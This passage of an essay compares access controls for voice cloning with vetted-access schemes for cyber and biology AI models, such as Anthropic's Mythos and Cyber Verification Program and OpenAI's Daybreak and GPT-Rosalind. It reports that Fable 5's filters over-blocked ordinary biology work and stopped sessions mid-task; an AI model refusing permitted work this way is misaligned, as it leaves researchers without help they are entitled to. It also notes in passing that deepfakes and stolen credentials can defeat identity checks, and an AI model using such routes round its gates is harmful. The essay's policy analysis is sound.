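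Sharma and colleagues describe how the norm can weaken. People begin with seemingly harmless fan projects that use a celebrity's voice, others start selling similar work, and eventually many assume that any publicly available voice is "fair game". They document examples of these stages but don't measure whether attitudes have changed. Consent checks plausibly strengthen the norm by reminding each customer that the voice belongs to someone. A box that everyone ticks without reading probably weakens it, because people learn from it that asking for consent is a formality.

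## Do the lessons carry over to cyber and biological capabilities?

Voice copying is an unusually hard test for access controls, because someone who fails one company's check can easily find another tool. A model that finds unknown flaws in software, or gives expert help with a dangerous virus, may have no free equivalent when its developer first builds it. Stopping a single person from misusing such a model could also matter far more than stopping one person from copying voices.

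Developers have reason to control access to such models because attackers and defenders want the same abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that a model that helps a security team find and fix vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into computer systems, can also help a criminal exploit them. Refusing everyone would deprive the defenders, and a public release would help both sides. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can instead admit chosen users, watch for misuse and withdraw access when it finds any.

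### Earlier ideas about release

OpenAI tried a simple version of this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a model of the same size. OpenAI's later delay with Voice Engine had a similar problem because other companies were already selling voice copying.

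Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later described a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale starts with the developer keeping the system entirely to itself, then moves through staged release, access through the developer's website, access through an API, and downloadable weights to a fully open release. Each step lets more people use and study the system but leaves the developer with less control.

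Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued for the middle of that scale. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model but controls what they can do with it and keeps them from copying or altering it. Microsoft's custom voices fit this description, and so do the main cyber and biology schemes of 2026.

### Anthropic's Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reported the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare. By then Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

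The first basis for access was an organisation's importance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on, and the launch list included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nearly 50 partners joined at the start, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

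Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company without the best model may lose customers to one that has it, so an AI developer's decisions about who gets access now affect competition in the security industry. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the developers keep dangerous abilities from the public while still selling them, which gives them a commercial reason to favour it.

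In June, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, which passed some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. From then on, Anthropic mainly restricted access to the version without that safeguard.

On 12 June, the US government then ordered Anthropic to withdraw access over national security risks, and the company suspended public use. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). No government seems to have intervened like this in any of the voice schemes. A developer that depends on official approval may have to exclude foreign defenders it would otherwise have admitted.

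Since 6 October, Anthropic has run a larger scheme with three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
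| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs independent evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A small firm without such evidence can apply if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference with the sensitive parts removed.

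A track record is much harder to invent than a statement of purpose, and it is stronger evidence than any voice service requires from ordinary customers. Some other requirements are still attestations, such as organisations' declarations that they use multi-factor authentication and, for the higher levels, that they do background checks.

Face copying also weakens the selfie and ID check. The FBI has warned that scammers use AI to generate identification documents, and a good enough live deepfake might pass for the person pictured on one. Someone who got through this way would reach only Defense Access, since individuals cannot apply for the other two levels.

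Anthropic normally requires admitted users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. A security firm needs separate approval before using the model for clients. In the simplest case, the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work.

The original October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubt about who it was, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Some honest applicants will fail on these grounds because of the country they work in, which they cannot change. Anthropic reviews every application for the top level together with the US government. But it moved Glasswing's members there without a new approval for current models, so early admission gave them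 a lasting advantage.

Access has continued to widen in the United States. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government.

The process can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a personal newsletter on software security, reports that Claude blocked the writer's security research one morning and Anthropic approved the writer's application that afternoon. One early applicant's experience doesn't show how others fared, and Anthropic does not appear to have published how many applicants it refused. Anthropic warns approved users that the software may still block some permitted work.

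### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its own scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added levels for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its named members include US Bank and the security companies Zscaler and SpecterOps. OpenAI also gave the American and British governments' AI testing bodies access to its GPT‑5.4‑Cyber model to examine its abilities and safeguards. The voice companies could copy this, because it lets someone outside the company test what happens after a customer is approved.

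The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and other identity checks similar to a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one logging in. Microsoft says a group used stolen credentials to reach its AI services. A security key would make that much harder, but it would not stop an approved user who turns out to be dishonest.

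Higher levels give members more access. Blue members get fewer refusals from two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but only Red members get fewer refusals from its Astra model. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs separate approval and must list the internet addresses it will connect from.

Daybreak excludes people under 18 and everyone in regions where OpenAI does not offer it. If a check fails, OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override or explain the decision. A researcher whom the software wrongly rejects may therefore never learn why.

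OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and asked their holders to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had let in anyone OpenAI should have refused.

### Vetted access for biology

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models are for life-science research, such as discovering drugs and planning experiments. In June 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to approved organisations. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

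According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the main safeguard is vetting customers. An applicant needs a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight, and a way to control which staff can use it. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse afterwards, but it does not run automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model produces them.

Like Microsoft with custom voices, OpenAI screens customers carefully before granting access and puts fewer obstacles in their way afterward. A vaccine researcher can then work without constant interruptions. But a screening mistake could be serious, and OpenAI relies on each customer to vet its own employees.

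OpenAI also did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on making biological threats. The model did worse than the standard GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting failed virology experiments, though it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on the other biological and chemical risk tests. Leaving out such training, like withholding a voice encoder, makes a model less dangerous no matter who gets access to it.

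OpenAI has steadily widened access to its GPT-Rosalind models. It had already offered them to vetted developers and US government partners working on public health and biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*) when it made them available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In October, it introduced sponsored access for university laboratories, which should help those that could not afford to pay (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). OpenAI published details of a newer model, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October.

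The benefits reported so far are mostly test scores. On questions drawn from real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show that approved customers have made discoveries they would otherwise have missed.

People outside established institutions have the most reason to complain. To request GPT-Rosalind, a company needs an Enterprise or Business agreement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's separate scheme for using its ordinary models in biology also admits only vetted organisations. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. An independent biologist with a good purpose but no organisation to vouch for it is in roughly the same position as the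 daughter who wants to copy her father's voice.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its filters follow and cut these diversions by about 85%, while still restricting areas such as virology and toxicology. It has since begun to offer exceptions to approved users, and its *Usage Policy* refers to verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

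The filters were strict because dangerous and useful biology look so similar. For example, Constantin notes that researchers can make a live vaccine only by growing the germ they want to stop. Checking credentials doesn't fully solve this problem either. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If they were real scientists, as the report suggests, checking their profession would have given them access. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no law guards against this kind of use.

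Biological design tools raise a separate problem because researchers commonly publish these specialised models, which predict or design molecules such as proteins and DNA, for anyone to download. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed "managed access" for the riskier tools, in which developers would limit them to users with a legitimate need. Users would probably qualify by holding a post at a recognised institution. Academic developers have reason to worry about these limits, because few have staff to review applications, and open sharing lets other scientists check and improve their work.

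Managed access would come too late for tools already in circulation. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA, on a task that involved making sequences that certain proteins would bind to. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did significantly worse. Anyone can get that ability from Ledidi, however strictly OpenAI vets its own customers.

### Five comparisons with voice and face copying

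| | Voice and face copying | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does a free equivalent appear? | It already exists | Probably within months | Exists for some design tasks, probably later for expert guidance |
| How many misusers could do great harm? | Usually many | A few | Possibly one |
| Is the legitimate group small and easy to identify? | No | Partly, but many defenders work alone | Mostly, through institutions |
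| Can anyone check a third party's consent? | Yes, if the person can take part | Only for tests of someone's own systems | No |
| Is misuse visible? | Often, but rarely the tool | Often only after a break-in | Perhaps not until people fall ill |

**Free equivalents.** By mid-2025, withholding voice copying in English gained a developer almost no time. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon abilities "they could not find anywhere else", according to Constantin. If that is right, someone Anthropic blocks cannot get the same help elsewhere. Cybersecurity is less clear. By the end of April, AppSec Santa noted, OpenAI was also restricting a cyber model to verified defenders, so Anthropic's closest rival was probably not far behind. Users whom both companies refuse gain nothing by switching between them. But downloadable models have tended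 to follow the best closed ones within months, and once one is good enough, restricting access will achieve less.

**The number of misusers.** Voice fraud does its damage through many separate crimes. If a gate prevents 90% of them, it prevents roughly 90% of the harm. A pandemic could start with one success, so the important figure is the chance that anybody succeeds at all. Suppose 20 people want to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and each would have a 5% chance of success with its help and none without it. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

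1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a gate keeps out 18 of the 20 would-be attackers, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 10%. With 200 would-be attackers, an equally good gate lets 20 through, and the chance is still 64%. These figures are invented, but they show why an imperfect gate can remove most of the danger when very few people want to cause a catastrophe, while even a good one may only postpone it when many do.

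More wrongful refusals are also worth accepting when the possible harm is greater. It would be well worth turning away 200 honest biologists to prevent an epidemic, even though that would delay any treatments they were working on, but not worth turning away 200 honest customers to prevent one prank with a cloned voice.

Almost anyone might have a legitimate reason to copy a voice. Advanced work on viruses, however, happens mostly in laboratories with an address, a safety officer and colleagues who know what everyone is doing, so a developer has something to check. Cybersecurity falls between the two. Large companies have security departments, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and many people who find flaws work alone. Anthropic admits such people to Defense Access but not to the higher levels. That caution is probably right, but a lone researcher may need the stronger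 tools to prove that a flaw is real.

The strongest voice checks work because the person to be copied can consent or refuse. Biology has no equivalent, because a disease could harm many people and no one can consent for all of them. In cybersecurity, a system's owner can authorise a test of it, and Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. But Anthropic has only the applicant's word for this, and the owner's permission does not control what a tester later does with a technique that also works on other people's systems. Developers therefore have to judge applicants' identity and purpose, which were the weaker checks in voice copying.

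Misuse of cyber and biological capabilities is likely to be harder to detect than misuse of copied faces. A fake video of a politician is meant to be seen by the public, so researchers could recognise Synthesia's actors in it. An intruder in a computer network usually tries to stay unnoticed, and a victim who finds the break-in may not know which model helped. Work on a biological weapon might leave no public sign for years. The lack of known misuse by approved customers is therefore even weaker evidence for these capabilities than it was for Microsoft's voices.

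The developer itself may see more, though. A scam script can be one short sentence that an honest person might also say, while a serious cyber or biology project probably involves a long series of requests. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for a pattern in those requests if they keep records of them. Anthropic's five cases suggest that this sometimes works, but no one can say how many similar cases the company missed.

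Overall, access controls look more promising for cyber and biology models than for voice and face copying, until free equivalents appear. Blocked users have fewer alternatives, honest users are easier to recognise, and each blocked misuse prevents more harm. The comparison is less favourable on consent and public visibility, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

### "Voice gates leaked, so gates do not work"

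A sceptic could use the record on voice and face copying to argue as follows:

1. Many gates on voice and face copying did not stop people from misusing the tools behind them.
2. People who were stopped could get much the same copy elsewhere.
3. Gates on cyber and biology models are similar in the respects that caused these failures.
4. Therefore, gates on cyber and biology models will not prevent much harm.

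The claim about leaks is true, but mainly for weak checks, such as ElevenLabs' old attestation and X's paywall. The schemes that vetted their customers have no known cases of fraud. That is only weak evidence that vetting works, but it makes the leaks elsewhere poor evidence against vetting.

The claim about substitutes is better supported, though more for determined users than for casual ones.

The best objection is that cyber and biological capabilities are not similar enough to voice and face copying. The same access control prevents far more misuse if few blocked attackers can find another AI system that is good enough, as in the earlier model of substitution. Anthropic's red-team applicants also have to provide much better evidence than a ticked box.

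A sceptic can reply that this difference will last only until someone publishes a downloadable model with similar abilities, which would make the third claim, and therefore the argument, much more plausible. This is a good reply for cybersecurity, where such a model may soon follow. But it shows that a gate is useful for a limited time, not that gates don't work.

### "A head start for defenders is enough"

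Supporters of restricted release can accept that a gate will not last. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A careful developer reaches a dangerous capability before attackers can get it elsewhere.
2. A gate keeps most attackers out during that interval.
3. Defenders use the interval to find the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.
4. They fix enough of those weaknesses before the capability spreads.
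5. Therefore, a temporary gate is enough to prevent most of the harm.

In cybersecurity, the early evidence for the third step is strong, given the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos found. The first two steps are plausible but harder to confirm, because a hostile government with a comparable model would have no reason to announce it, and no developer can be sure that every approved user is honest.

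Fixing the flaws is the biggest difficulty. Anthropic said in an update on Glasswing that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the many vulnerabilities that models like Mythos can find. Finding a flaw may take a model minutes, but someone then has to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it.

Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws a month and fix 300. After six months, they have fixed 1,800 and 4,200 remain open. If a better model doubles the rate of discovery but repairs go no faster, 10,200 remain open after the same six months. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws. Publishing a repair can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated.

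Anthropic's partial answer is that many Glasswing partners also use Mythos to write repairs and to check new software before release, which keeps some flaws from reaching the public. If Mythos speeds up repairs as much as discovery, a few months could be very valuable. That time would help a large company that updates its own servers more than a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains.

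The argument is even weaker in biology. Software makers can patch millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to a large population takes much longer, and defenders may not know which disease to prepare for. OpenAI gives vetted public health teams better tools, which is sensible preparation, but it doesn't give them a fixed list of weaknesses to work through.

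A head start also helps only those who receive it and act on it. Banks had more than 20 months of warning while OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, yet some were still introducing voice authentication at the end of that period. Glasswing at least gave its partners the tool and a list of specific problems to fix. Organisations outside the programme benefited when a partner fixed software they used, but they could not use the tool early to check their own.
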